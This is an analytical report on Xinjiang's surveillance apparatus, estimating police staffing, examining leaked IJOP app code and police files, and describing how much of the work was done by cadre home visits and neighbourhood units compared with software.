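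The few independent staffing figures are consistent with a large force, but none is enough to establish its size. Qira's 810 camp assistants imply about 2,600 assistants in the whole county, more than 2 percent of the estimated police force of the entire region. Qira could hardly have reached that number if most of its posts had stayed empty. In a May 2017 internal speech, which Zenz authenticated, Chen said that 100,000 police and People's Armed Police were pursuing suspects. This is weak support because he was boasting and his figure combined the two forces.

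### Two rates that look wrong

The Xinjiang estimate holds up fairly well under this check, but the national rate published with it is too high. Zenz estimated that China had 2.625 million police in 2017, or 212 per 100,000 people. China had about 1.375 billion people in 2015, so the rate should be about 191. The ratio of Xinjiang's rate to the national rate should then be 2.5, not the published 2.3 that Carrdus repeats. In the pessimistic case it falls to about 1.7.

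A separate problem probably has the opposite effect, making Xinjiang's lead look too large. The national estimate starts from 2 million uniformed police in 2011 and adds an allowance for later growth, so it seems to leave out many assistants whom other provinces already employed, while Xinjiang's figure includes its assistants. Xinjiang almost certainly had more police per head than the rest of China, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

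The other, larger mistake is in the number of convenience police stations per person. China Brief gives Xinjiang 323 stations per 100,000 people and Tibet 216. By the article's own numbers, Xinjiang had about 7,500 stations for 23.2 million people, which is 32 per 100,000, and Tibet had just over 700 for 3.2 million, or about 22. Both published rates are ten times too high, presumably because they are rates per million. The comparison between the two regions still holds, since the error affects both equally.

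The total of 7,629 convenience police stations is sound, since the minister of public security had no obvious reason to get the number wrong. He praised Xinjiang's 7,629 stations in a secret address to officials there (Zhao, 2018, *Speech Given While Listening to the Report on Public Security*).

### The forces that adverts miss

Many of the people who policed Xinjiang were not recruited through these adverts. The largest group may be the People's Armed Police. Zenz cites a press figure of 70,000 troops in 2013 and anecdotal reports of 200,000. Carrdus thinks 200,000 is feasible because Xinjiang has at least seven detachments and a provincial detachment can have up to 30,000 troops, according to one analysis. But he also describes those seven detachments as similar to army regiments, which usually have a few thousand soldiers at most, so his argument doesn't support the higher figure, though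 it could still be right.

The counts also leave out the secret police of the Ministry of State Security, whose numbers are unknown. It is less clear whether the counts include the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state settlement corporation with its own police and prisons. Zenz and Leibold excluded its recruitment in their first article, but China Brief included it six months later. Carrdus lists its police among the forces missing from the rate of 478, though the rate may include some of them. He also treats the rate as covering only regular police and adds up to 70,000 assistant police, which counts the assistants twice because the rate already includes them.

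Police adverts also leave out people whom the government borrowed or conscripted. Zhao reported that his ministry had sent 1,200 police to Xinjiang's detention centres, that the Ministry of Justice had sent 2,500 officers to the region's prisons in 2017 and 2018, and that the authorities had mobilised 60,000 border residents to guard the frontier. Grid volunteers and visiting cadres don't appear in the adverts either. The state also passed some of the work to businesses. China Brief describes firms having to buy metal detectors and hire private guards, and a Kashgar resident told the South China Morning Post that every mall and gated housing estate had a checkpoint at its entrance.

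### East Germany and Hong Kong

The best-known comparison from these figures is with East Germany, which had about 453 regular police per 100,000 people in 1989. Xinjiang's figure is slightly higher, at 478. But it exceeds East Germany's only if the government filled at least 69 percent of Chen's posts, and the best guess is 71 percent.

The comparison also leaves out the Stasi, which had one officer for every 166 people, or about 600 per 100,000, more than the regular police. The equivalent figure for Xinjiang is secret. Counting paramilitary troops would add 140 per 100,000 to East Germany's total and 297 to Xinjiang's, using the lower press figure for the People's Armed Police. Zenz warned that the comparison shows only how large the recent intakes were and cannot measure a state's capacity for surveillance or coercion.

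Hong Kong had 409 police per 100,000 people in 2017, so by the original estimate Xinjiang had only 17 percent more. Yet Hong Kong had no mass internment and no checkpoints every few hundred metres. Two places with similar numbers of police per head can treat their residents very differently, depending on what the police do and who else helps them.

### What the stations, cameras and grids required

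Convenience police stations account for most of the hiring, and they were staffed for fast responses. Zenz and Leibold report that Chen wanted officers to respond to any sign of trouble in under a minute. Zhao spoke of one to three minutes. To respond that quickly, the government needed posts close to where people lived, staffed day and night.

In Hotan prefecture, each station had six officers, who worked 12-hour shifts with three on duty at a time. Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 504 hours of work a week. Six officers would each have to work 84 hours to cover this, which fits what officers told Radio Free Asia about their shifts. With a 40-hour week, a station would need 12 or 13 people, which is also the number of assistant posts that Xinjiang advertised per station. Staffing all 7,629 stations at that level would take about 96,000 people, close to the number of police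 posts in Chen's first year.

Some of this is coincidence, since stations varied in size and those in Aksu had quotas of 20 to 30. But it suggests that the number of people hired had little to do with how much data the police had to read. Better cameras might have shown officers where to go, but the police would still have needed officers stationed nearby to arrive in under a minute.

Urumqi is the clearest example of people and equipment increasing together. The city had 160,000 cameras and 1,000 people watching them. Another 86,000 or so people worked on its 6,281 grids, roughly one for every 47 of its four million residents. It also planned 949 convenience police stations, which at 12 assistants each would need more than 11,000 people. Software that did all the camera-watching would have replaced 1,000 workers out of tens of thousands.

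Region-wide figures show the same pattern over time. Investment in telecommunications, software and information technology rose from 5.1 billion yuan in 2013 to 10.1 billion in 2014, and the government planned 24 billion for 2017. Police hiring rose sharply in 2016, whereas it would be expected to slow after 2014 if the early purchases had mainly replaced police.

This is good evidence against simple substitution but weaker evidence for complementarity, because a government that wants much more control, as Chen's did from 2016, will hire more people and buy more technology even if each camera saves some labour. The new job titles are more direct evidence that technology created work. Xinjiang began hiring police technicians and first advertised for video surveillance staff in 2014, and first advertised for internet surveillance staff in 2015. But there were few of these jobs compared with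 jobs on patrols and at checkpoints.

### Hiring as employment policy

Zenz and Leibold argue that the jobs themselves helped to keep the region stable. If so, the headcount may exceed what surveillance required, which is the main objection to using these numbers as a measure of labour intensity.

Assistant police jobs in the poor Uyghur south were advertised at about the same wages as those in the richer north. In Kashgar prefecture, a year's pay at the regional average was five times the annual disposable income per person. China Brief calculates that Xinjiang's larger private companies added only 38,000 jobs between 2014 and 2015, less than half the number of security posts in Chen's first year. The security measures were also destroying other jobs, because checkpoints slowed trade, firms went bankrupt, and officials forced Uyghur migrants back to villages with little work.

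The government also wanted Uyghurs in particular for many of these posts. One county in Hotan reserved 204 of 254 assistant posts for them, according to Radio Free Asia. In three recruitment drives in Kashgar prefecture in 2015 and 2016, 83 percent of those hired were Uyghurs, though Zenz notes that the sample is not representative. Some Uyghurs took the job because they thought it would protect them from persecution, or because it let them leave a village they otherwise couldn't. Young men with a police wage also had more to lose by opposing the government.

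Even so, several facts suggest that the force was not mostly surplus. Some officers worked 24-hour shifts for months without a day off, and some posts went unfilled, both of which are signs of too few staff. If the main aim had been to give poor people an income, the government could have advertised fewer posts and paid the wages it promised.

The location of the jobs doesn't fit a welfare programme for Uyghurs either. In 2016 and 2017, only 35.5 percent of the advertised posts were for areas where Uyghurs made up at least 40 percent of the population, compared with 71 percent of the posts for village and neighbourhood police in 2012. Chen was putting police everywhere in Xinjiang, including in areas with few Uyghurs.

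In March 2017, a county in Kizilsu prefecture sent teams to other provinces to recruit 600 Han police. It offered nearly 9,000 yuan a month, about double the average for an assistant, and free apartments for married recruits. This was an expensive way to find staff when thousands of local people needed work. The county may have wanted men it trusted more or failed to find enough recruits nearby, and neither reason has to do with providing local jobs.

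In June 2018, nearly two years after the hiring began, Zhao told officials that the shortfall in police was "indeed very large". This is probably the best evidence against the objection, because he was speaking in secret and had no reason to disguise a jobs programme from the people running it. But he was talking about formal police positions, which assistants cannot fill, and he was responding to requests from local leaders, who had a strong incentive to ask Beijing for more staff.

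The essay *Recruiting Loyal Stabilisers* describes how the Production and Construction Corps recruited Han from inner China as farmers, teachers, police and prison guards, partly to settle them in Xinjiang. A guard may therefore be worth hiring as a settler even if the prison already has enough guards.

The cost of the assistants is limited evidence that all of them were needed. If the government filled 75 percent of the assistant posts from Chen's first year and paid the advertised wages, the annual bill would be about 3.6 billion yuan, or just over $500 million. That is about 6 percent of the $8.3 billion that Xinjiang spent on internal security in 2017, according to the NZ Herald. The rest paid for the regular police, the camps and the equipment, and the camera maker Hikvision won contracts worth at least $290 million. The government could therefore afford some surplus staff, at least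 as long as Beijing helped to pay. But Qira was already complaining in its budget that it lacked money for many projects, the Taipei Times reported.

The objection is therefore partly right. The government valued the jobs for their own sake and would probably have kept some of them if machines could have done the work. But the long shifts, the empty posts and the recruits from other provinces suggest that most of the staff were doing work the authorities wanted done. Most of the hiring followed from Chen's decision that controlling the region required a police station every 300 metres, whether or not it did.

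## Police software and leaked files: what machines did and what people did

Recruitment adverts show how many people Xinjiang's government wanted to hire, but not how those people shared the work with machines. Leaked software and police files are much better evidence of that. The main sources are a copy of the app that officials used to communicate with the IJOP, four secret bulletins from June 2017, and a large database from the Urumqi police. They cover roughly 2016 to 2019, during the mass internments, so the system may work differently now.

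### How researchers took the app apart

In early 2018, Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the app, made by a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned military contractor behind the IJOP. The researchers had no username or password, so they brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, to reverse engineer the app, or take it apart to work out how it operates. Cure53 recreated many of the screens that officers would have seen. Other screens would not load, but their code listed the questions and drop-down menus. Someone who knew the real app recognised the results.

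This method shows what the app required officers to do. Because the researchers never connected to the police servers, they couldn't see what officers typed, how many people the IJOP flagged, or how the central system chose them. Some of the code may also have been unused. The study's first edition reported that the app used face recognition from Face++, a Megvii product. Megvii objected, and Human Rights Watch found that this code, which was part of the login function, did not work. The app did have a separate function for comparing a face with an identity photo.

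### From a petrol station to a police visit

Suppose a Uyghur shopkeeper fills up his brother's car in late 2017. The example is invented, but its steps come from the app's screens and code.

The police probably already have a profile of him, and officials typed in much of it. They used the app's forms on home visits, on the street, in the camps and elsewhere to record details such as height, blood type, religious status and activities abroad. In some settings they also had to record whether the person belonged to any of 36 suspicious "person types". About a third of these types seem to depend on what somebody had noticed, for example that a man collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm" or seldom used his front door. Most of the others could come from official records or earlier flags.

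At the petrol station, machines collect the data. From July 2016, stations in Xinjiang began using equipment that read number plates, and drivers had to swipe their identity cards before buying fuel. The IJOP apparently received these records and compared the buyer with the car's registered owner. In this case they differ, so it flags the shopkeeper. A clerk could make the same comparison in about a minute, but an office of clerks could not make it for every driver in the region every day. In Human Rights Watch's *China's Big Brother App* (2019), Maya Wang describes the IJOP as a "system of systems" that also drew on cameras, street checkpoints, schools and housing compounds.

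The flag reaches a local officer's phone as an "investigative mission", with the shopkeeper's details and the reason for suspicion. People do nearly all the work from this point. The officer has to find him, question him and choose an explanation from a menu, such as that he borrowed, bought or rented the car. On some missions the officer also has to search the person's phone, or record bank details, relatives and any use of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. Finally, the officer reports whether the man seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further.

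Other flags worked similarly. If a household used an unusual amount of electricity, an officer had to ask why, and the menu of answers included new appliances, renovation and farming. If someone stayed abroad too long, officers questioned the family. Officers also had to investigate people just because a relative had a new phone number or had gone missing, so one change in the records could lead to several visits.

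Some of this work existed only because the databases were poor. The app sent officers to find out why an identity card had gone "off-grid", meaning that the system had lost track of it. The possible reasons included the owner's departure from Xinjiang, criminal detention and political education. An officer might therefore search for someone whom another part of the government had locked up. Better links between databases would have made that search unnecessary without any advance in AI. The operators of a different Xinjiang tracking database left it unsecured. EFF concluded that the surveillance was real but questioned the operators' competence.

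The app sent the officer's report back to the IJOP with the phone's GPS location. It also scored officials on their progress and let superiors monitor them, which presumably made it harder to report a visit that never happened. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard to keep up with the IJOP that their eyes were red.

The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), an investigation based on the Urumqi police database, describes a real mission of this kind. The IJOP ordered police to investigate a chat group called "Travelers" after someone in it offered free trips to Yunnan province. The group had more than 200 members, many of them relatives of detainees. The police rounded up one man, who had never heard of the group. They wrote that they did not suspect him of anything, but they still confiscated his phone and had a cadre watch his household, apparently because of his sister's religious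 activities five months earlier rather than the chat group.

The order reads as if an analyst wrote it, because it summarises recent intelligence and includes questions about the organisers' motives. If so, some messages that the police called IJOP notifications were human judgements that the software only delivered.

### At the checkpoint

People at Urumqi checkpoints went through an identity check, usually with face recognition. A fixed camera could scan the face automatically, or an officer could scan it with a phone. If the screen showed yellow, orange or red, officers questioned the person and might arrest them. The IJOP app could also show officers an instruction for someone it recognised: collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

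The Intercept published one screen on which the software offered five possible matches for a face and rated the best one 95.58 percent likely to be correct. The instruction was to arrest the person immediately if the match was right and otherwise to collect information, so the officer still had to decide whether it was right.

At checkpoints, the machines mainly replaced a guard's memory. Alim, a former detainee whom Human Rights Watch interviewed, moved around freely for a week after his release. Then an orange alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police escorted him to a station, where an officer explained that they updated the list every day. No guard could have memorised a new list every day, but police still had to come and get him.

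The Urumqi database records more than two million checkpoint stops over two years, in and around a city of 3.5 million. The true number of checks was probably much higher. In one week of April 2018, officers at the 40 convenience police stations in Qidaowan precinct searched 2,057 people's phones and scanned 935 faces. At that rate, officers at all 949 stations planned for Urumqi would have searched about five million phones in two years. The Qidaowan officers reported no suspects that week, but they sent in 237 intelligence reports.

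The phone searches took up little of the staff's time. Nurmuhemmet, another former resident, told Human Rights Watch that officers plugged in his phone and returned it after five minutes. At that rate, 2,057 searches take 171 hours. Forty stations with three people on duty around the clock, as in Hotan, use 20,160 hours of labour a week. The searches would therefore take up less than 1 percent of those hours with one officer per search, and less than 3 percent with three. Identity checks, patrols and waiting for incidents presumably filled most of the rest. Faster scanners would have saved almost no jobs, because Chen had staffed the stations for fast responses.

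### Searching phones without an officer

Phone scanners cost little compared with the assistants needed to stop people in the street and plug in their phones. Byler reports that Qitai county, where Baimurat worked, spent at least $65,000 on phone-scanning systems in 2017, at $2,000 to $3,000 each. That sum would buy between 21 and 32 scanners, and was about what five assistants on Baimurat's salary earned in a year.

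The Urumqi police also forced residents to install an app, Jingwang Weishi, that searched their phones without an officer. It compared the files on each phone with a list of banned files and reported any matches. In 2023 Human Rights Watch found what appear to be the app's results in the database that The Intercept had obtained. In nine months of 2017 and 2018, the app made nearly 11 million searches of 1.2 million phones. It found banned files on about 1,400 phones, or roughly one in 860.

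At two minutes each, 11 million searches with a handheld scanner would have taken about 367,000 hours. That is full-time work for 235 officers over the nine months, not counting the time needed to stop people. The automated searches are the clearest example in the leaks of a machine doing police work by itself. They also created little follow-up work, since 1,400 phones in nine months is about five a day for the whole city.

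It is less clear that the app reduced the number of police. Without it, the police would probably have searched far fewer phones rather than hired 235 more officers. Even if it did replace 235 people, Urumqi's planned convenience police stations needed more than 11,000.

The technology was simple. The app calculated a hash for each file, a short code that depends on the file's exact contents, and looked for that code on the police list. Identical copies of a recorded sermon have the same hash, but a new recording of the sermon has a different one, so the app would miss it. A match also doesn't show who saved the file. According to Byler, police detained Baimurat's cousin because somebody had used the cousin's second-hand phone to download a video of a Uyghur protest, which the cousin had no way of knowing.

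People also had to maintain the list. In March 2018 it had about 50,000 entries, which the police had labelled, and a 2019 version had 73,314. More than half of the matched files were common religious material, such as readings from the Quran, though only 12 percent of the flagged phones contained any. About 42 percent of the phones held violent or gruesome material.

### Rules and machine learning

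The petrol station flag follows a rule that a person wrote, which is to investigate if the buyer is not the car's owner. In machine learning, programmers instead give the software many past cases, such as the records of residents whom officials have already judged trustworthy or untrustworthy. The software finds combinations of facts that predict those judgements and uses them to score new people. It might learn that high electricity use matters only for people who also phone relatives abroad, without anyone having written that rule.

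The app's missions suggest that the system ran mostly on rules, since they usually give one specific reason, such as a mismatched phone or an absence from home. Human Rights Watch judged that much of the IJOP seemed to run on such rules, but could not tell how far the central system used more advanced methods. For example, the system could have flagged "unusual" electricity use with either a fixed limit or a trained model. Researchers linked to CETC and the Xinjiang police had published a paper on predicting how threatening a person was from patterns of electricity use. The paper shows that they were interested in such a model, but not that the IJOP contained one.

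Some experts make stronger claims. ICIJ, the international consortium of journalists that obtained the June 2017 bulletins, quotes James Mulvenon, a specialist in Chinese classified documents, who describes the IJOP as a machine-learning platform that replaces human judgement. His expertise qualifies him to judge whether the bulletins are authentic. But the bulletins contain lists and totals with no explanation of how they were calculated, and ICIJ itself calls the algorithm unknown.

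Byler writes that the system became smarter with each suspicious face or name that police logged, but a blacklist also catches more people as it grows, without any learning. He told The Intercept that its documents showed growing use of machine learning, and cited the 935 face scans in Qidaowan. Modern face recognition relies on machine learning, so the scans are good evidence that police used AI to identify people, but not that AI decided who was suspicious. The scans also averaged only about three per station per day.

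The difference affected how much labour the police needed. Crude rules flag many people who have done nothing of interest to the police, and an officer has to spend time on each one. A good model might flag fewer. But Chen had told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up", so they had little reason to want a shorter list.

### One week in June 2017

The bulletins are the best evidence of how long the lists were. According to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*, they reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, and two people who had seen the signature of Zhu Hailun, the region's security chief, recognised it on the papers. Mulvenon found that the documents matched every official template he knew. The Chinese embassy in London called the leak "pure fabrication", but there is no good reason to doubt the documents.

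Bulletin No. 14, dated 25 June 2017, reports that the IJOP had produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". ICIJ says this took seven days, while The Irish Times' *China Cables* says six. The Irish Times also specifies that the figures cover four areas of southern Xinjiang, so the total for the whole region was probably higher. It gives the fullest breakdown of what happened next:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
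|---|---|---|
| Sent to camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not in any of these groups | 419 | 1.7% |
| **Total** | **24,412** | **100%** |

Police failed to find some of the people they could not detain. Others had died, and somebody else was using their identity cards. The bulletin also described some students and government officials as "difficult to handle". Officers had to find all of this out for themselves after the software had produced a name.

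### Who decided

Officials did "verification work" before detaining anyone, according to The Irish Times, but they seldom let people go. They sent 89 percent of 18,485 people to camps or criminal detention and put the rest under surveillance. That total excludes the people they couldn't detain and the 419 with no recorded outcome.

Officials may have treated a flag as an order and approved it almost automatically, in which case the software had made most of the decision. Or the IJOP may have been returning information that local officials had entered earlier about people they already distrusted. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and both may be.

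Other leaks suggest that local officials had real discretion. A document from Qaraqash county (also spelled Karakax) records verdicts on residents alongside reasons such as "prayed regularly" and "religious knowledge comes from grandfather". Anderson, Morgret and Szadziewski, who analysed it for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, found that local officials made and recorded these judgements and had wide, arbitrary power over people. Human Rights Watch also obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, and thinks the IJOP flagged them first and officials then evaluated each person.

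A ruler's loyalty problem is smaller if his officials only have to follow a list, because they need less initiative and conviction. Mulvenon thinks the IJOP did "infantilize" the people who carried out its instructions. But junior officers still had to record in the app whether each person seemed suspicious. An officer who wanted to protect a neighbour could choose "borrowed the car" and report nothing more, as long as nobody checked.

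### The labour that software saved and created

Finding 24,412 people takes a lot of work. Suppose, for illustration, that each case took two officers four hours each, including the search, the interview and the report. That would take about 195,000 hours, or nearly 4,900 people working one 40-hour week, not counting transport or guarding the camps. If officials spent much less time than that, the verification can't have been very thorough.

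By contrast, the software could search far more records than clerks could have checked by hand in any useful time. In another bulletin, Zhu reported that 1,869,100 Uyghurs in Xinjiang had used a file-sharing app called Zapya in the previous year. The analysis linked some of them to "unauthorised imams" and others to people who had gone abroad and not returned. It also identified 32 who had joined terrorist organisations, about one user in 58,000. This analysis needn't have involved machine learning, since matching the list of users against other lists would have been enough.

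People also did some of the analysis, and evidently read the tips that residents sent in. Police in one Urumqi district told residents to stop sending useless ones, such as reports of children urinating in a lift, because processing them took so much "manpower and time".

Much police work also began without a flag. In one week, police in Urumqi's Weihuliang precinct registered 605 people from southern Xinjiang, investigated 383 of them and inspected 367 phones. They were targeting migrants as a group, which requires no algorithm. One Urumqi precinct received 40 IJOP notifications in 2018, according to a document that The Intercept saw. If that is the figure for the whole year, it averages less than one a week and is far smaller than the thousands of phone checks in Qidaowan. The precincts may not be comparable, and notifications were increasing in 2018 and 2019. Still, the large number of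 flags in southern Xinjiang in June 2017 was probably not typical of every place and year.

In *The Karakax List*, Zenz calls Xinjiang's system of government "labor-intensive" and argues that it replaces trust in minority citizens with control. The leaked files support the "labor-intensive" description for collecting data and especially for acting on it. The strongest support for seeing the system as high-tech comes from matching records, where software did work that would have required a very large number of clerks. The police had never employed those clerks, so there were few existing jobs for the software to eliminate.

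This also limits Clarke's claim that surveillance technology made the mass sorting of the population possible. Village officials with paper files could not have picked out 1.87 million users of a phone app, but they could have listed the men who prayed regularly or had beards, and many of the reasons in the Qaraqash document are of that kind.

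## Party cadres in villages and homes

Officials and neighbours were best placed to notice who prayed regularly, but hardly any of them appear in counts of Xinjiang's police. Work teams lived in the villages, cadres stayed with families, neighbourhood committees oversaw residents, and groups of ten households had to watch one another. Together, these people may have worked as many hours as the police.

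### Work teams in the villages

The 200,000 cadres the Party sent out from 2014 came from government offices and were part of a three-year village campaign, according to the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2016). The campaign is called Fanghuiju for short, after a slogan about visiting the people, benefiting them and bringing their hearts together. Leibold describes the cadres as rotating through the villages, which means far fewer than 200,000 were there at any one time. If each served one year, an average of about 67,000 were there at once.

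More than 10,000 teams went to rural Xinjiang in 2017, according to an AFP report in Hong Kong Free Press (2018). *Violent Paternalism* (Byler, 2018) describes one team of eight to ten people. If that size was typical, 80,000 to 100,000 people worked in the villages that year. The posting was full-time, and one early participant told Byler he got ten days' leave every 90 days.

The teams had six official tasks, including improving livelihoods, promoting religious harmony and maintaining stability. In Moyu county, cadres from the regional science department helped 52 households raise chickens. In December 2015 they displayed the project's earnings, 800,000 yuan, in a heap of banknotes before paying the money out. But Leibold found that senior officials put stability first and required the teams to do "information gathering and intelligence work".

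In early 2017 a team from a regional university moved into Akeqie Kanle, a village in Qaraqash (Moyu in Chinese), the county whose leaked records listed regular prayer as a reason for suspicion. Work teams at that time had orders to enter every home at least once a week and to visit "key individuals" daily. These included religious people, passport holders, people who could not read, and all males aged 16 to 45. The university team put up fliers asking villagers to report themselves or others. It compiled dossiers and met daily to review its findings. By June it had gathered almost 100 leads with the help of informants, and it asked the authorities to step in. Within four months of the team's arrival, more than 100 people, a fifth of the village's adults, had disappeared into detention and camps.

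The university published most of this itself to advertise its zeal, so it may have exaggerated. Still, a fifth of adults is believable for a southern village, given the estimate that the authorities detained 5 to 15 percent of Muslims across the region.

Cadres had been identifying suspects for years by then, though in much smaller numbers. In 2014, cadres and security staff in Turpan identified 3,152 people as at risk of extremism, and by August officials had declared 3,087 of them reformed, mostly after one-on-one talks. Leibold estimates that such targets made up about 1 percent of the local Uyghur population. Between 2014 and 2017 the authorities introduced the IJOP, but Chen Quanguo also arrived and the authorities ordered mass detentions. Cadres continued to go door to door in much the same way.

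One manager's daughter told Byler that her father had to visit every household in his village every day for 90 days, in a group of two or three. A village the size of Akeqie Kanle might have 200 households. If a team of nine split into three groups, each group would have to make about 67 visits a day. At ten minutes each, the visits would take 11 hours, before anyone typed up the results. The daughter said her father slept six hours a night at most. Even with such long days, the team must have kept many visits very short or skipped some.

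### Stays in family homes

A second programme sent officials to live with families as their "relatives". In October 2016, about 110,000 officials began visiting homes in southern Xinjiang every two months, according to Human Rights Watch (2018). Byler reports that they focused on families with a member the police had imprisoned or killed. In December 2017 the government sent more than a million cadres to spend a week in people's homes, and from early 2018 they had to stay at least five days every two months.

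*The “Jieqin” Campaign*, the Xinjiang Documentation Project's summary of Chinese academic work on the programme, gives the same schedule. It reports that by the end of 2017 the Party had paired all of the region's cadres, about a million people, with 1.5 million families. The China Project's *Hosting the hostage* (2020) describes these visitors as over a million Han civilians, but if the total covers every cadre, it must include many Uyghurs and Kazakhs.

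The requirements were stricter in some places. Cadres in Wensu county had to spend at least eight days a month in villagers' homes, and families in Bayin'gholin prefecture had to take in cadres for up to 14 days a month. The American television station KVIA reported that one former resident had to host four officials per visit because the authorities had assigned one to her and one to each of her three children.

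The figure of a million visitors overstates the labour involved, because they were part-time. If 1.1 million cadres each spent 30 days a year in homes, they spent 33 million days in total, equivalent to about 132,000 full-time jobs at 250 working days a year. This is slightly more than the estimated 113,000 police in 2017, though many police worked far longer than a normal week. Adding the work teams would bring the total above 200,000, with some double counting because their members also had "relatives". The stays did not always take cadres away from other work. In Wensu, some finished a day at the office and then carried their bedding to a villager's house.

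Official counts of the visits look doubtful. By November 2018, the state newspaper Global Times claimed that 1.1 million civil servants had made 49 million visits since 2016, or about 45 each. At six stays a year, each would have made only 12 in two years. The newspaper may have counted each day or short call separately, but cadres also had good reason to pad their records because their superiors graded them.

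### What the visitors looked for

Byler's account is the best evidence of what happened inside the homes. After two years of research in the region, he returned in spring 2018 and met Han state workers in Uyghur districts and towns. He spoke in person and online to about a dozen people who had made the visits or were close to someone who had. He also drew on interviews with Uyghurs and a manual for visitors in Kashgar prefecture.

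The sample is small, and Byler found part of it through his friends. Some of the most detailed testimony is second-hand, including the daughter's description of her father. Byler's Han contacts also knew that criticising the campaign could put them in danger. So the interviews can show how the work was done and what some participants thought of it, but not how common each attitude was.

Much of what visitors wrote down was ordinary census material, such as age, income, schooling and what the house was made of. They also looked for signs of religion, such as greeting a neighbour in Arabic, fasting during Ramadan or keeping a Quran. The manual told visitors to check whether the family seemed flustered by their arrival, had too many knives, or watched video discs instead of state television.

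When observation was not enough, visitors could set small tests. They offered the host a cigarette or a beer, or held out a hand to someone of the opposite sex and watched whether the person flinched. Some brought minced meat, suggested making dumplings, and waited to see whether anyone asked what meat it was. If the adults seemed to be hiding something, visitors were to question the children.

Street cameras could not have collected this information, and a phone scanner would have missed most of it. But surveillance technology also helped the visitors. The manual told them to say that they had been monitoring all of the family's calls and internet use, and that lying was therefore pointless. Whether or not that was true, the threat of electronic surveillance made the interview more effective. Visitors then entered their notes in online forms for the security databases.

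The cadres judged attitudes as well as behaviour. A Uyghur man whom Byler calls Alim feared for his sister-in-law because she still acted "a little bit defiant" when state workers came. Visitors' recommendations helped decide who stayed at home and who went to a camp. The manager's daughter said her father took villagers' "education level" into account, and that people who had trouble blending into mainstream culture went to the camps or to evening and weekend classes.

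Indoctrination filled much of the rest of the visit. Cadres taught Mandarin, explained Xi Jinping's ideas and took families to flag-raising ceremonies. Official handbooks advised village teams to influence parents through their children and to spread propaganda at night markets, according to the Xinjiang Documentation Project's *Hundred Questions and Hundred Examples*. It is unclear how much of this persuaded anyone. Byler's Uyghur contacts said they acted friendly out of terror, and one team was puzzled to find its gifts in the corner weeks later, apparently unused.

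### Neighbourhood committees and ten-household units

*The Architecture of Repression* (2021), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), explains how cadres' notes led to decisions. It draws on thousands of Chinese-language sources, including the leaked Urumqi police database, local budgets and state media reports. It describes a "Trinity" of neighbourhood or village committee officials, police and visiting work teams that jointly ran each neighbourhood. According to Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*, the three groups met each morning to assign home visits and investigations, and again each evening to decide what to do about the results, including whether to send anyone for re-education.

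ASPI calls the neighbourhood committee the "principal arbitrator" of re-education. If so, local people in a meeting often decided whom to detain, even when a flag had started the case. *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021), a summary of the ASPI study in The Strategist, describes the case of Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old in Urumqi whom police caught using a file-sharing app. His neighbourhood committee eventually "sentenced" him to three years in prison. While he was in detention, committee officials visited his family six times in one week to see how they were behaving and whether they were emotionally stable. Software could have detected the app, but the visits that followed were human work.

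The study's footnotes, which China Digital Times reproduces, cite a state news report, official notices from Altay and Turpan, and an Urumqi police record as evidence of the twice-daily meetings, so the practice was not confined to one city. The police records of home visits come largely from a single district of Urumqi. They are good evidence of what officers reported there, but visits to homes in a Hotan village may have been different. Britain's foreign ministry funded the research, and Beijing has attacked ASPI's credibility, but most of the study's sources come from the Chinese state itself.

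Ten-household joint defence operated below the committees. Chen had used it in Tibet, and it reached Urumqi around May 2017. In the system Qu describes in *Extending Grassroots Power and Mobilizing the People*, every ten neighbouring families or shops formed a unit with a leader, who organised patrols, visited the other nine and recruited informants. Members had to keep shields, helmets and sticks, and practise fighting off terrorists every afternoon under a policeman's guidance. If someone attacked one household, an alarm alerted the other nine and the nearest police station.

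The units also did follow-up work for the IJOP. In June 2017, the party ordered them to help investigate people the system had flagged for using the file-sharing app Zapya.

Leaders got a few hundred yuan, but almost nobody else received pay, and most members had to buy their own equipment. If the system covered all four million residents of Urumqi, at three people per household, the city alone would have had about 133,000 unit leaders, more than the estimated number of police in the whole region. Qu relies heavily on Chinese studies that present the system as well designed, but shopkeepers who lost part of every afternoon to drills probably did not all patrol as keenly as those studies suggest.

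Imperial China's *baojia* system also grouped families in tens, but it punished all of them for one family's crime. Qu found no evidence of collective punishment in Xinjiang.

### Why the Party used people

One explanation for using cadres is that no machine could do the job. The China Project points out that the home had been one of the few Uyghur spaces beyond the reach of high-tech surveillance. A cadre could sit at a family's table, notice that the host had refused a beer, and ask the eight-year-old about it, which no device on sale in 2017 could do. If this explanation is right, better technology would reduce the need for cadres.

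The other explanation is that the Party wanted mass participation in order to bind officials to the campaign and intimidate households. Several features of the family stays are hard to explain otherwise. The campaign aimed at "full coverage" of three groups, including the cadres themselves. The Party sent everybody, including doctors and editors, and some of the visitors could barely manage a greeting in the local language, whereas an intelligence agency would pick people who spoke Uyghur and knew what to look for.

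Cadres had to produce a signed "heart-to-heart card", group photos, a record of their visits and an essay about their feelings. Only the visit record needed to contain anything about the family. Superiors rated the work outstanding, pass or fail, and the rating affected the cadres' careers. Two of Byler's contacts said they or their friends would have lost their jobs if they had refused to take part, and that taking part guaranteed a promotion.

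None of this proves the motive. Bureaucracies often ask for photographs because they are easy to check, whatever the real aim is. The Party also gave priority to religious people, migrants and the families of former detainees, which makes sense if it wanted information about them. But the cadres' participation was clearly more than a side effect. Science and Technology Daily listed six tasks for the village campaign, and the first was to change the cadres' own style of work.

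Intimidation did not depend on good information either, because a visitor who learned nothing could still frighten a family into taking down a prayer rug. One official post told work teams to make detainees' families understand who had brought this on them and whom they should thank for "loving kindness".

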